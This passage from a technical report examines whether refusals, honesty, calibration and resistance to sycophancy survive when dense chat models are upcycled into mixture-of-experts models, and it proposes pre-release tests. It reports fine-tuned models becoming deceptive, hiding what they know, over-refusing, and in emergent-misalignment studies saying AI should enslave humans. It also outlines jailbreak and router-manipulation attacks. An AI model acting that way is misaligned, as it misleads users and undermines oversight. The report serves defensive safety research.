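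Fine-tuning experiments seem to conflict with the theory. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama3-8B on the science questions in ARC-Challenge. Its calibration error on held-out questions was lowest early in training and then rose, while accuracy barely improved. They used the same kind of loss but passed repeatedly over a small dataset, and a model can become certain of answers it has memorised. An upcycling run mostly uses text the model has not seen recently, so the theory is probably the better guide. Even so, its authors call the central claim heuristic, and any new post-training after upcycling could damage calibration again.

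A before-and-after comparison also depends on how researchers measure confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) covers 216 combinations of dataset, model and confidence measure, and reports large differences between calibration before and after fine-tuning. Calibration could also change a lot from one pass through the data to the next.

### Admitting ignorance

Fine-tuning can make a model say less often that it does not know. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with answers. The model then became much less likely to say so when a question had no answer.

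Shi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal states to separate answerable from unanswerable questions, and the classifier still worked well on the fine-tuned model. Honesty also recovered after only 60 steps of training on suitable examples. They conclude that the fine-tuned model could still recognise the limits of its knowledge but had stopped expressing them. This resembles the finding that fine-tuned dense models recognise harmful requests without refusing them.

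The rebound is weaker evidence than it looks. On questions about things that don't exist, honesty training raised the model's F1 score from 35.5 to 68.3. F1 rewards a model for declining unanswerable questions and penalises it for declining others, but if half the questions are unanswerable, a model that declines every question still scores 67. Training also narrowed the gap between how often the model declined unanswerable and answerable questions, from 13.8 points to 8.9, so the model had mostly learned to decline more questions of both kinds.

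Another method gives better support for their conclusion. Shi and colleagues returned selected neurons to their pre-fine-tuning values and adjusted them to fit the rest of the model. The gap on the same questions then grew to 35.8 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%.

After upcycling, further training may teach the model the answer to a question it used to decline, and it would then be a mistake to keep saying "I don't know". Refusals of harmful requests don't have this problem, because a request for a nerve agent is still harmful after another trillion tokens. Benchmark scores give little help in finding outdated "I don't know" answers, because most benchmarks give them the same zero as a wrong answer, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out.

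Fine-tuning on ordinary chat data does not always reduce honesty. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on several datasets designed to make it honest, and on Alpaca, an ordinary chat dataset, as a control. The model trained on Alpaca also scored high on honesty. The researchers suggest that ordinary chat data may teach honesty. The training may instead have weakened Qwen's tendency to conceal censored facts, much as it weakens refusals in other models.

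### Flattery and deception

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured several behaviours separately. They fine-tuned eight open models, apparently all dense, on 13 datasets that teach a narrow bad behaviour, such as giving incorrect financial advice. They then tested the models on other subjects and calculated how far each behaviour had shifted:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

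A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves in every answer counted. The table gives averages over the datasets for four of the models. The last column shows the change in how often each model refused.

| Model | Made-up facts | Sycophancy | Deception | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.64 | −6.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.45 | −4.1 points |
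| Gemma-3-4B | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.58 | +3.8 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.43 | +0.9 points |

Both Gemma models became more deceptive without becoming noticeably more sycophantic, and both refused slightly more often. The deception figures make the changes look larger than they are, because the models already gave deceptive answers in 46–70% of cases before training. A shift of 0.43 from a starting rate of 60% means a rise to about 77%. Ministral lost nearly 7 points on capability tests, so some of its made-up facts may be mistakes.

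For 12 of the datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers. These models hardly changed, so the damage came from the content of the bad answers rather than from fine-tuning itself. This is mildly reassuring for upcycling on ordinary text, though these runs were short and used LoRA.

Sycophancy could also fall during upcycling, because it comes partly from post-training. Human raters often prefer answers that agree with them, so reinforcement learning from their ratings can teach a model to agree. Further training on web text might weaken that habit, or it might weaken the effect of later post-training that taught the model to stick to its answers when users disagree.

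### Obeying the system prompt

Many chat models learn in post-training to follow the developer's system prompt when a user asks for something that conflicts with it. A model has to use the special markers around each message to tell the two apart. Further pretraining on ordinary web pages, which lack these markers, gives the model no practice at this. It would barely change the markers' input embeddings but would change the layers that process them. A model could therefore still follow instructions well but become worse at prioritizing the system prompt over the user's request.

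This is an inference from how training works, and the results on converted models don't test it. The five-expert BAR model was worse at following precise instructions than the chat model it came from, but the instructions in that test came from only one source.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also cause bad behaviour far outside it, which Betley, Tan and colleagues called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. On unrelated questions, the models then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* also reports emergent misalignment after reinforcement learning and in models that had no safety training. So it involves more than a model losing its trained refusals, and a lab can't rule it out by converting a base model instead of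 a safety-trained one.

The varied text used in upcycling seems unlikely to trigger it. The risk is greater later, when the lab or a customer fine-tunes the upcycled model on a narrow task. If MoEs were more resistant than dense models, that would matter at this stage.

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models* describes fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B on insecure code and unsafe medical advice. The sparser models, which use a smaller share of their experts on each token, showed less emergent misalignment. But the three models come from different developers and differ in much more than sparsity, and three models would fall in perfect order by chance one time in six. The correlation is also only among MoEs, so it doesn't show how they compare with dense models.

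The second paper, *When Thinking Backfires* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025), does compare MoEs with dense models, but it measures compliance with harmful requests rather than emergent misalignment. The team fine-tuned four pairs of models on mathematics and tested them with 300 harmful requests. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of answers that GPT-4.1 rated 3 or higher for harm on a five-point scale. The "careless solutions" are long worked answers that the team had rewritten to include poor reasoning habits, such as confirming a first guess without checking it.

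| Dense model and MoE | GSM8K: dense | GSM8K: MoE | Careless solutions: dense | Careless solutions: MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | +8.7 | −0.1 | +22.2 | +21.1 |
| Phi3.5-Mini, Phi3.5-MoE | +5.8 | +0.7 | +21.3 | +5.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B | +11.3 | +14.2 | +7.7 | +36.0 |
| OLMo2-1B, OLMoE | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +4.6 |

After training on GSM8K, harmfulness rose by an average of 6.5 points in the dense models and 3.6 in the MoEs. After training on the careless solutions, it rose by about 13 points in the dense models and 17 in the MoEs. Mixtral accounts for the reversal. Averaged over the other three pairs, harmfulness rose less in the MoEs on both datasets.

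The MoEs' advantage may come partly from each expert training on only some of a small dataset, in which case the advantage would shrink with longer training. Training length also matters for emergent misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on insecure code, it had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 but was still no more misaligned than the version trained on secure code. By step 40 it was much more misaligned than that version, so a short experiment could make a vulnerable model look resistant.

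Schreiber and Goldstein's results also count against the idea that sparsity alone protects a model. Only two of their 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned with both random seeds, and these are very sparse MoEs. They attribute this to the models' size, but their largest open dense model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not compare dense models and MoEs at the sizes where the effect was consistent.

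### Were any of these models upcycled?

Mixtral is the only MoE in these comparisons that appears to have been upcycled, though Mistral has not confirmed this. OLMoE was certainly not upcycled. An appendix to Yan and colleagues' paper also lists Qwen1.5-MoE, which Qwen did upcycle, but their main results use Qwen3-30B-A3B.

If Mixtral did come from Mistral-7B, the two are the closest example here of a dense model and an MoE upcycled from it. Yan and colleagues trained both on five mathematics datasets, and harmfulness rose more in Mixtral every time. After training on long solutions without the careless reasoning, it rose by 29.2 points in Mixtral and 0.3 in Mistral-7B. This may be because Mixtral's experts specialise little, so training on mathematics changes the same experts that handle harmful requests. But Mixtral is also the least sparse of the four MoEs and went through its own post-training,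 so upcycling may not have contributed to the difference.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by safety-training the public *Drop-Upcycling* checkpoints, both dense and upcycled, and then fine-tuning them on reckless medical advice. That data would suit such small models better than insecure code, because it caused misalignment in all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it.

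## Ways to carry safety through the conversion

A lab that wants its upcycled model to keep refusing the nerve-agent request can act before the conversion, during the continued training or afterwards. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from short fine-tuning runs on dense chat models, or from models that were already MoEs when they were safety-trained.

### Before the conversion: refusals that tolerate change

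One option is to make refusals harder to lose in the first place. Teaching safety during pretraining is one way to do this, but it is too late for a finished model. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, change the reinforcement learning stage instead. Their method, FRPO, assumes that later training will turn the model π into some nearby model Q, and it maximises the reward that the worst such Q would get:

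maximise over π the lowest value of E[r] under Q, for all Q with KL(Q ‖ π) ≤ ρ

Here r is the reward for an answer and ρ is how far later training may move the model. Sabbaghi and colleagues show that, leaving out the usual penalty for straying from the starting model, this comes down to maximising the following for each prompt:

−λ · log E[exp(−r/λ)]

A smaller λ gives bad answers more weight. Suppose model A gets a reward of 1 for 95% of its answers and 0 for the rest, while model B always gets 0.93. Ordinary reinforcement learning ranks A higher because A averages 0.95. With λ at 0.2, the formula gives A about 0.58 and B 0.93, so FRPO ranks B higher.

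The team applied FRPO to two existing chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts. After fine-tuning on Alpaca or GSM8K, both models refused more harmful requests than versions trained with GRPO, the standard algorithm that FRPO modifies without adding computation. The FRPO version of Mistral learned the mathematics just as well (56.2% on GSM8K, compared with 55.5%), so it didn't stay safer by learning less.

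However, FRPO protects only against small changes. Across 48 fine-tuning settings, most runs stayed within a KL divergence of 0.3 per token, and beyond that the models stopped being helpful. Upcycling could easily exceed that limit. *SPRI* measured a divergence of 1.64 after plain copying, although in the opposite direction and on a speech model. FRPO might still slow the loss of refusals during upcycling, but nobody seems to have tested this.

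### During the continued training: replay and related methods

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treat the loss of refusals as a case of forgetting and borrow remedies from continual learning, the study of how models can learn new tasks without losing old ones. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. Then they used LoRA to fine-tune it on mathematics, film-review sentiment or code, and compared six methods:

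- Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores safety examples together with the safe model's logits, its scores for every possible next token before the softmax. It penalises changes in those scores.
- Refresh Learning mixes stored safety examples into the new data and takes a small "unlearning" step before each update.
- A-GEM uses stored examples to check each update. If an update would raise the loss on them, A-GEM removes the part that does so.
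- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no safety examples. It runs the safe model on the new data and penalises differences between the two models' final hidden states.
- Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to each weight according to its importance for safety.
- MagMax merges weights after training, keeping the largest change to each weight from either stage.

The table shows harmfulness scores in per cent.

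| Method | After mathematics | After sentiment | After code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| DER | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |

The methods that used stored examples during training kept harmfulness below 2%. They needed only 250 examples for the mathematics run, or 5% of the new data. DER lowered the GSM8K score by 2.8 points and made the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts. When a tenth of the mathematics data was harmful, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary fine-tuning.

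DER and LwF look easiest to adapt to upcycling because they compare outputs or hidden states rather than weights. The MoE has the same vocabulary and hidden-state size as its dense parent, so the dense chat model can serve as the reference. EWC would have to keep every expert's weights close to those of the old feed-forward layer, which would limit the divergence between experts that makes upcycling worthwhile.

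The length of an upcycling run is a bigger obstacle for replay. Ten thousand safety examples of 500 tokens each come to 5 million tokens. The lab would have to repeat them 2,000 times to fill 1% of a trillion-token run, and the model would probably memorise them instead of learning a general rule. A smaller share might be enough, but these experiments are too short to show how small.

### What replay teaches and what it preserves

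*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) separates two signals that replay can give a model. "Exposure" trains the model to write the refusals and helpful answers stored with the replayed examples. "Distillation" trains it to match the original model's logits on the same examples. The experiments used neither signal, each one alone, and both together.

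They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks in sequence: code, German summaries and science questions. Each task had 5,000 examples, and replay added the same 500 examples each time, 350 of them harmful requests and 150 harmless. The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders, with over-refusal measured on XSTest.

| Version | Mistral harmfulness | Mistral over-refusal | Llama harmfulness | Llama over-refusal |
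|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.1 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 38.3 | 3.5 |
| Exposure | 1.0 | 28.0 | 1.2 | 24.9 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 1.4 | 10.5 |

Exposure made Mistral much safer than it had been at the start, but it also raised over-refusal on the harder prompts of OR-Bench from 13.0% to 66.4%. Distillation kept both models close to their original behaviour, so Mistral still answered about half of all harmful requests.

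Exposure lowered Mistral's harmfulness by 68.6 points when used alone, but by only 39.6 points when distillation was already in place. With both signals in use, making half of the replayed requests harmless cut Mistral's over-refusal on OR-Bench by 11–15 points in two task orders, but raised its harmfulness by 1–6 points.

These results help explain why DER, which relies on distillation, did so well in *Unforgotten Safety*. The model in that paper had just been through dedicated safety training, so it had good behaviour to preserve. A lab that is satisfied with its dense chat model should probably prefer distillation during upcycling, while exposure suits a lab that wants the MoE to refuse more than the dense model did.

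### Choosing the training text

A lab could also leave out the training examples that damage safety the most. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measure how large a gradient each training example produces and keep the 20% of examples closest to the median. The largest gradients tended to come from tasks with very short answers, which differ most from a chat model's usual wordy style.

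One study trained three chat models on four tasks in a row and averaged their harmfulness scores over the stages. Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% when trained on all the data, 31.1% on a random selection and 10.2% on data chosen by the study's selection method. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 44.2%, 31.9% and 18.3%. The method needs no safety data, but it adds 51% to the computation.

Filtering examples by gradient size would be much harder in upcycling. A lab that keeps one example in five needs five trillion tokens of text to train on one trillion. Gradient size also might not identify the pages that weaken refusals, because hardly any web text resembles a chat model's answers.

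Two methods from earlier sections also act during training. BAR freezes its anchor experts, but this did not preserve its chat skills. Kim and colleagues' drift penalty requires a router that has already had safety training.

### After the training: repeating post-training

The most direct remedy is to post-train the MoE from scratch. This also has the longest record on upcycled models, since Qwen2-57B-A14B and the Marco models were post-trained after conversion. The amount of training varies enormously, from the short Marco recipe to the very long K2-Horizon one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is harder to repeat because it requires human judgements and several models running at once, and it can become unstable.

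Repeating post-training replaces the old behaviour, so the MoE may not refuse the same requests as the dense model. If the original data are no longer available, the lab could write new harmful and harmless requests and train the MoE to match the dense chat model's answers or probabilities. The Marco team did something similar with larger Qwen models as teachers. The MoE would also learn the dense model's mistakes.

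### Adding the weight difference back in

There may be a much cheaper shortcut. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, subtract a base model's weights from those of its chat version and add the difference to a base model that has had further pretraining:

τ = θ_chat − θ_base

θ_new = θ_continued + τ

"Chat Vector" further pretrained the base version of LLaMA-2-13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese, then added τ, the difference between the original chat and base models' weights. On prompts chosen to draw out toxic text, adding τ lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.16 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The chat model scored 0.11 after the same further pretraining. Adding the chat behaviour afterwards therefore worked better than carrying it through the training, although toxicity is only a rough guide to refusal.

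Later work summarised in *GIFT* (2026) transferred such differences from one model version to another, for example from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. The lab needs both the base and the chat weights to do this. Without them, it has to repeat the full instruction tuning, as *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out.

Huang and colleagues designed the method for models with the same architecture. In an upcycled MoE, the attention layers still have their old shapes, so the lab can add their part of τ directly. The feed-forward part, S, has to go into every expert:

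Wᵢ = W_base + Uᵢ + S

Uᵢ is the change that continued training made to expert i. Right after plain copying, Uᵢ is zero, so adding S turns every expert into the chat model's feed-forward layer. Once the experts have diverged, adding S can affect each one differently. For example, S might strengthen a hidden unit that responded to requests for weapons in the base model. After further training, that unit could respond to chemical names in expert 3 and to closing brackets in expert 7. Strengthening it would then do little for refusal and might damage other skills.

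Nemotron's experts moved far from the original layer during upcycling, so this is a serious concern. The conversion method can add further complications:

- If the lab cut the dense layer into slices and scaled them up, it has to cut and scale S in the same way.
- If it replaced some hidden units with random ones, as in Drop-Upcycling, those units have no counterpart in S.
- The router has no counterpart in τ either. It learned to route the base model's hidden states, and adding τ changes them.

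A shared expert that has stayed close to the dense layer would be the most promising place to add S. Trying this would take very little compute because it requires no training. A lab could add τ to checkpoints saved throughout an upcycling run and see when this stops restoring refusals.

### Safety training designed for MoEs

Ordinary safety fine-tuning is the obvious way to restore refusals that an upcycled model has lost, but Liang and colleagues warn that in an MoE it can appear to work without repairing the unsafe experts. Training can lower the loss by changing the router so that it sends harmful requests to experts that already refuse them. A new jailbreak may then reach the unsafe experts.

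Their main evidence is the experiment in which restoring OLMoE's old routing undid much of its safety training. They also built an attack that adds text to a harmful request, chosen to make the model comply while avoiding the repaired experts. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary safety fine-tuning and 12% after their own method, RASA. RASA repeats three steps:

1. Pair each plain harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers.
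2. Find the experts that run more often on the jailbreak versions. Freeze the router and train only these experts to refuse.
3. Freeze the experts and train the router to treat the jailbreak versions like the plain ones.

After RASA training on three kinds of jailbreak, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave safe answers to all the test prompts of those kinds, up from 4–9%. Over-refusal rose from 5% to 24%, compared with at least 50% after ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. RASA was much weaker against an attacker who adapts over several turns, where even an extended version produced safe answers only 45–55% of the time.

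For upcycling, RASA's greater limitation is that it needs a model that still refuses plain harmful requests. If the long training has removed those refusals, the lab has to restore them another way first.

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, start from the concern that safety depends on too few experts, and try to spread it over more of them. They rank the experts by how often they run on a mixture of safety and general data, and give each one a cost:

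cost = 1 / ((f + a) · (100 − f)²)

Here f is the expert's percentile, with 0 for the most used, and a is a constant. The cost function is lowest at f = (100 − 2a)/3, which is the 20th percentile for the value of a chosen for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The method avoids rarely used experts because training them did the most damage to general skills, and it avoids the most used experts because they had little room to improve. An optimisation step then picks the final set, staying close to the model's existing routing. During training, the router learns to send safety-related requests to these experts and to route everything else as before.

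| Model | Version | Safe answers on WildJailbreak | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Original | 43.4% | 56.0% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7% | 16.2% |
| | MESA | 90.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Original | 75.3% | 96.7% |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0% | 65.6% |
| | MESA | 97.7% | 96.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning hurt mathematical ability so much that the training settings or the style of the example answers may be partly to blame. The main comparison also doesn't include a test of over-refusal, so some of the safety gain could come from the model refusing harmless requests.

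Sun and colleagues found that an attack that directly manipulates the router of DeepSeek-V2-Lite never succeeded after ordinary safety fine-tuning, so the routing weakness that Liang and colleagues found may not affect every MoE. MESA may also help less with a plainly upcycled model. If the model's experts run about equally often, as load balancing encourages, ranking them by use would mostly pick up noise.

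SEAL, proposed by Meng and colleagues, adds LoRA adapters to the shared experts and trains only those, leaving the router unchanged. It uses preference training on about 41,000 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. The adapters have at most 0.25% as many parameters as the model.

| Model | Harmful requests: before | Harmful requests: after | Jailbreaks: before | Jailbreaks: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
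| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% | 15.6% | 66.4% | 57.5% |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | 61.3% | 8.5% | 70.1% | 46.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% | 2.4% | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% | 1.1% | 31.9% | 24.0% |

The table shows harmfulness scores. Qwen1.5-MoE is the most relevant model because Qwen made it by upcycling. It improved the least in relative terms on direct requests. But its chat training came after the conversion, so the result shows that SEAL can strengthen an upcycled model's refusals, not that it can recover refusals lost in the conversion.

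Meng and colleagues also compared shared and routed experts on Qwen1.5-MoE, using a variant of SEAL that protects existing safety-related neurons. Training the shared expert alone lowered harmfulness on direct requests to 13.1%. Training three routed experts, which together have about as many parameters, lowered it only to 22.2%, and training both lowered it to 8.2%.

SEAL can't help a model without shared experts, and the basic upcycling recipe doesn't create them. It can also make a model more harmful if the shared expert is small. When an attacker disabled safety-related neurons in the routed experts of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, harmfulness was 13.2% with SEAL and 5.9% without it.

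### If the original safety data were lost

A company that upcycles another developer's open chat model usually has the weights but not the safety training data. A lab can also lose access to the safety training data for its own model if staff leave or a data licence expires.

| Method | Without the original safety data | Tried on an upcycled model? |
|---|---|---|
| FRPO | Works with new prompts and a reward model | No |
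| Replay by exposure | Works with substitute examples | No |
| Replay by distillation | Works with substitute prompts and the dense chat model | No |
| LwF | Works with the dense chat model alone | No |
| Gradient-based selection | Works, needs no safety data | No |
| Repeating post-training | Impossible in its original form; the dense model can teach | Yes, mostly on converted base models |
| Weight difference | Works with the dense base and chat weights | Apparently not |
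| RASA | Works with public requests if some refusals remain | Possibly, on Mixtral |
| MESA | Works with public data | No |
| SEAL | Works with public data and a shared expert | Yes, on Qwen1.5-MoE |

Most of the methods would still help without the original safety data, because public safety datasets can replace it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did not have the developers' safety data for Mistral or Llama. They took their replay examples from the public dataset WildJailbreak, and distillation still kept both models near their original behaviour.

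LwF is the only method in the table that works during training and needs only the old chat model. But running that model on every token could add up to a third to the training compute, and matching its outputs everywhere would limit the new learning that upcycling is meant to allow. LwF also failed when a fifth of the new data was harmful, with harmfulness reaching 55.6%.

Losing the dense chat model would be worse than losing the data. Distillation, LwF and the weight difference all require the model, and the remaining methods would mostly teach new refusals instead of preserving old ones. Those refusals would replace only part of what was lost, because the public datasets behind RASA, MESA and SEAL mainly concern harmful requests. The dense model's weights also contain whatever it learned about admitting ignorance, resisting flattery and following the system prompt. Distillation could pass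 on these behaviours too, if the lab's prompts elicit them.

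## What a lab should check before release

Before releasing an upcycled chat model, a lab should test five models, including the finished one. This is a proposal based on experiments with related models, not a description of existing practice.

### Five models to compare

| Label | Model |
|---|---|
| D0 | The dense chat model, after its safety training |
| D1 | D0 after further training on the new text, without conversion |
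| M0 | The MoE straight after conversion |
| M1 | M0 after training on the same text as D1 |
| M2 | M1 after renewed safety training |

The lab should use the same prompts, sampling settings and judge for all five. The next table shows what each comparison isolates, using invented refusal rates on harmful requests as an example.

| Comparison | What it isolates | Refusal rates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
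| M0 with D0 | The conversion | 98% → 98% | 0 |
| D1 with D0 | The new training text | 98% → 90% | −8 points |
| M1 with D1 | The architecture | 90% → 84% | −6 points |
| M2 with D0 | What users will notice | 98% → 97% | −1 point |

In this example, M1's refusal rate is 14 points lower than D0's, and D1 shows that the new text alone accounts for 8 of those points. Without D1, the lab might attribute the whole drop to the experts and the router, and miss that adding safety examples to the text would address the larger part of it.

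M1 and D1 can be compared fairly only if they train on the same text in the same order, with the same learning-rate schedule. The learning rate matters most, since it largely determined how far Nemotron's experts moved from their original weights. Even then, a difference attributed to "architecture" could come from the router, the extra parameters or conversion damage that training has not repaired. If M0 already refuses less than D0, the lab should fix the conversion before it interprets the later results.

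D1 is the expensive part. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token, training a dense 15-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²² operations, and the lab may never release the model. Lou and colleagues trained such a data-matched dense baseline, but used it to compare capability. A lab could save money by training D1 on only the first tenth of the tokens and comparing it with M1 at the same point. But it might then miss a later drop in refusal, because refusal in dense models has sometimes persisted early in training and then fallen suddenly.

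If the lab converted a base model, the most useful comparison is between M2 and a chat version of the dense model.

### What to test

| Check | Models |
|---|---|
| Difference in next-token probabilities on safety prompts | M0 and D0 |
| Refusal and over-refusal by topic, language and conversation length | All five |
| Honesty, calibration, sycophancy and obedience to the system prompt | All five |
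| Which experts the harmful prompts reach | M1 and M2 |
| Safety with the released number of active experts and numerical precision | M2 |
| Refusal after harmless fine-tuning | D0 and M2 |

The check on next-token probabilities takes very little compute and should come before the long training run. D0 writes answers to several hundred harmful and harmless prompts. The lab then runs both models over those answers and records the KL divergence at each token. The set-up in *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* is meant to match the dense model's output at the start, so the divergence should be close to zero with a set-up like that one.

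The result also limits how much refusal can have changed. Averaged over D0's answers, the divergences at the individual tokens add up to the divergence for a whole answer, K. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality then gives:

|refusal rate of M0 − refusal rate of D0| ≤ √(K/2)

If the divergence averages 0.0001 per token, K is 0.01 over 100 tokens, and the refusal rate can't have changed by more than about 7 percentage points. If the first 20 tokens determine whether an answer is a refusal, K is 0.002 and the limit is about 3 points. The actual change will usually be much smaller. For a divergence like the 1.64 that *SPRI* measured after plain copying, the formula gives no useful limit, so the lab has to generate answers from M0 and count the refusals.

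After training, the lab should report refusal rates by topic, since routing seems to follow topic. It should also report them by language, especially if the new text is mostly in one language. Each harmful prompt should have a harmless partner on the same subject, such as a question about treating nerve-agent poisoning, to show whether the model still refuses one and answers the other. To test long conversations, the lab can put the same harmful request at the start of a chat and after ten harmless exchanges.

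After training on so much ordinary text, M1 may continue the user's question instead of answering it. The lab should count these replies separately from refusals and also report a capability score.

To test honesty, the lab has to measure a model's knowledge separately from whether its answers reflect that knowledge. For example, the lab can select questions that both D0 and M2 answer correctly when asked neutrally, then have the user object and count how often each model abandons the right answer. A similar test can put the system prompt and the user in conflict. To check whether the model still admits ignorance, the lab can ask about things that don't exist, as long as it also measures how often the model declines questions that have answers.

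The expert check tests whether the harmful prompts and their answers reach every expert. For each layer, the lab counts how many tokens each expert processes at the end of the prompts and in the first few words of the answers. With 1,140 prompts and five answer tokens each, the average expert processes about 180 tokens in a layer that routes each token to 8 of 256 experts. Uneven routing could still leave some experts with no tokens, and those experts would go untested. The lab can find ordinary prompts that reach them and write harmful requests on the same subjects. Routing drift is useful only for comparing M2 with M1, since D0 has no router.

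If a model has dedicated safety experts, a lab can check more directly by measuring how much router weight they receive on harmful and on harmless prompts. Both measurements matter because the first training stage of *UpSafe°C* leaves the model unable to tell harmless requests from harmful ones.

The final safety tests should use the exact version that the lab will release, with the same number of active experts, because that number affected BAR's safety score. Numerical precision could matter too. If a lab trains a model with 16-bit numbers and serves it with 4-bit ones, rounding can reverse the order of two nearly equal router scores and so change which expert is used. Dense models don't have this risk, although they can also lose accuracy from rounding.

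Finally, the lab should fine-tune D0 and M2 on the same harmless examples and test refusal again. Customers will fine-tune the released model, and two models that start with equal refusal rates may not lose refusal behavior equally fast. The lab should try several learning rates and compare the models at points where they have learned the new task equally well. Otherwise, one model may look more robust only because it learned less.

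### How many prompts the tests need

A fall in refusal from 98% to 96% doubles the number of harmful answers, but a small test will probably miss it. If p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, the number of prompts needed per model is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of a false alarm when the models don't differ, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). For rates of 98% and 96%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 prompts per model.

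| Refusal falls from 98% to | Prompts per model |
|---|---|
| 97% | 3,820 |
| 96% | 1,140 |
| 94% | 370 |
| 90% | 130 |

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed, because the lab can then use McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which the models differ. Suppose D0 refuses and M2 answers on 3% of all prompts, and the reverse happens on 1%. The refusal rate again falls by 2 points, but about 780 prompts are enough to detect it. If the rate falls by 2 points and M2 refuses nothing that D0 answered, about 390 are enough.

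Asking the same question several times helps less than it seems to. With m answers to each of n prompts, the effective sample size is:

n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Four answers to each of 300 prompts, with a correlation of 0.8, are worth about 350 separate prompts, not 1,200.

Errors by the judge also increase the number of prompts needed. If the judge misses a fifth of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, a real rise in unsafe answers from 2% to 4% appears as a rise from 2.6% to 4.2%. The lab then needs about 2,040 prompts per model instead of 1,140.

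A test that finds no significant difference does not show that two models are equally safe, because it may have been too small to detect one. It is better to decide in advance how large a fall in the refusal rate on harmful requests would be acceptable, then check whether the confidence interval rules out a larger one. If both models have a true refusal rate of 98%, testing each on about 770 prompts gives an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 2 percentage points.

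On the most dangerous requests, a model that shows no failures in 300 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 1%, since (1 − 0.01)³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts to get nerve-agent instructions would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure.

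These numbers apply to each group the lab judges separately. Twenty combinations of topic and language would need about 22,800 prompts, and with 20 separate tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Dividing the 5% threshold by 20 lowers that chance to at most 5% but raises the requirement to about 2,170 prompts per group, or 43,400 in all. At 500 tokens per answer, each model would generate about 22 million tokens, which is tiny next to a trillion-token training run. Writing 43,400 distinct harmful prompts would be harder than generating the answers.

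The lab could repeat the final safety training with several random seeds to see how much the result varies by chance. Testing one trained model on more prompts can't measure that variation, and repeating the whole upcycling run would cost too much.

### Does a new architecture trigger new tests under EU rules?

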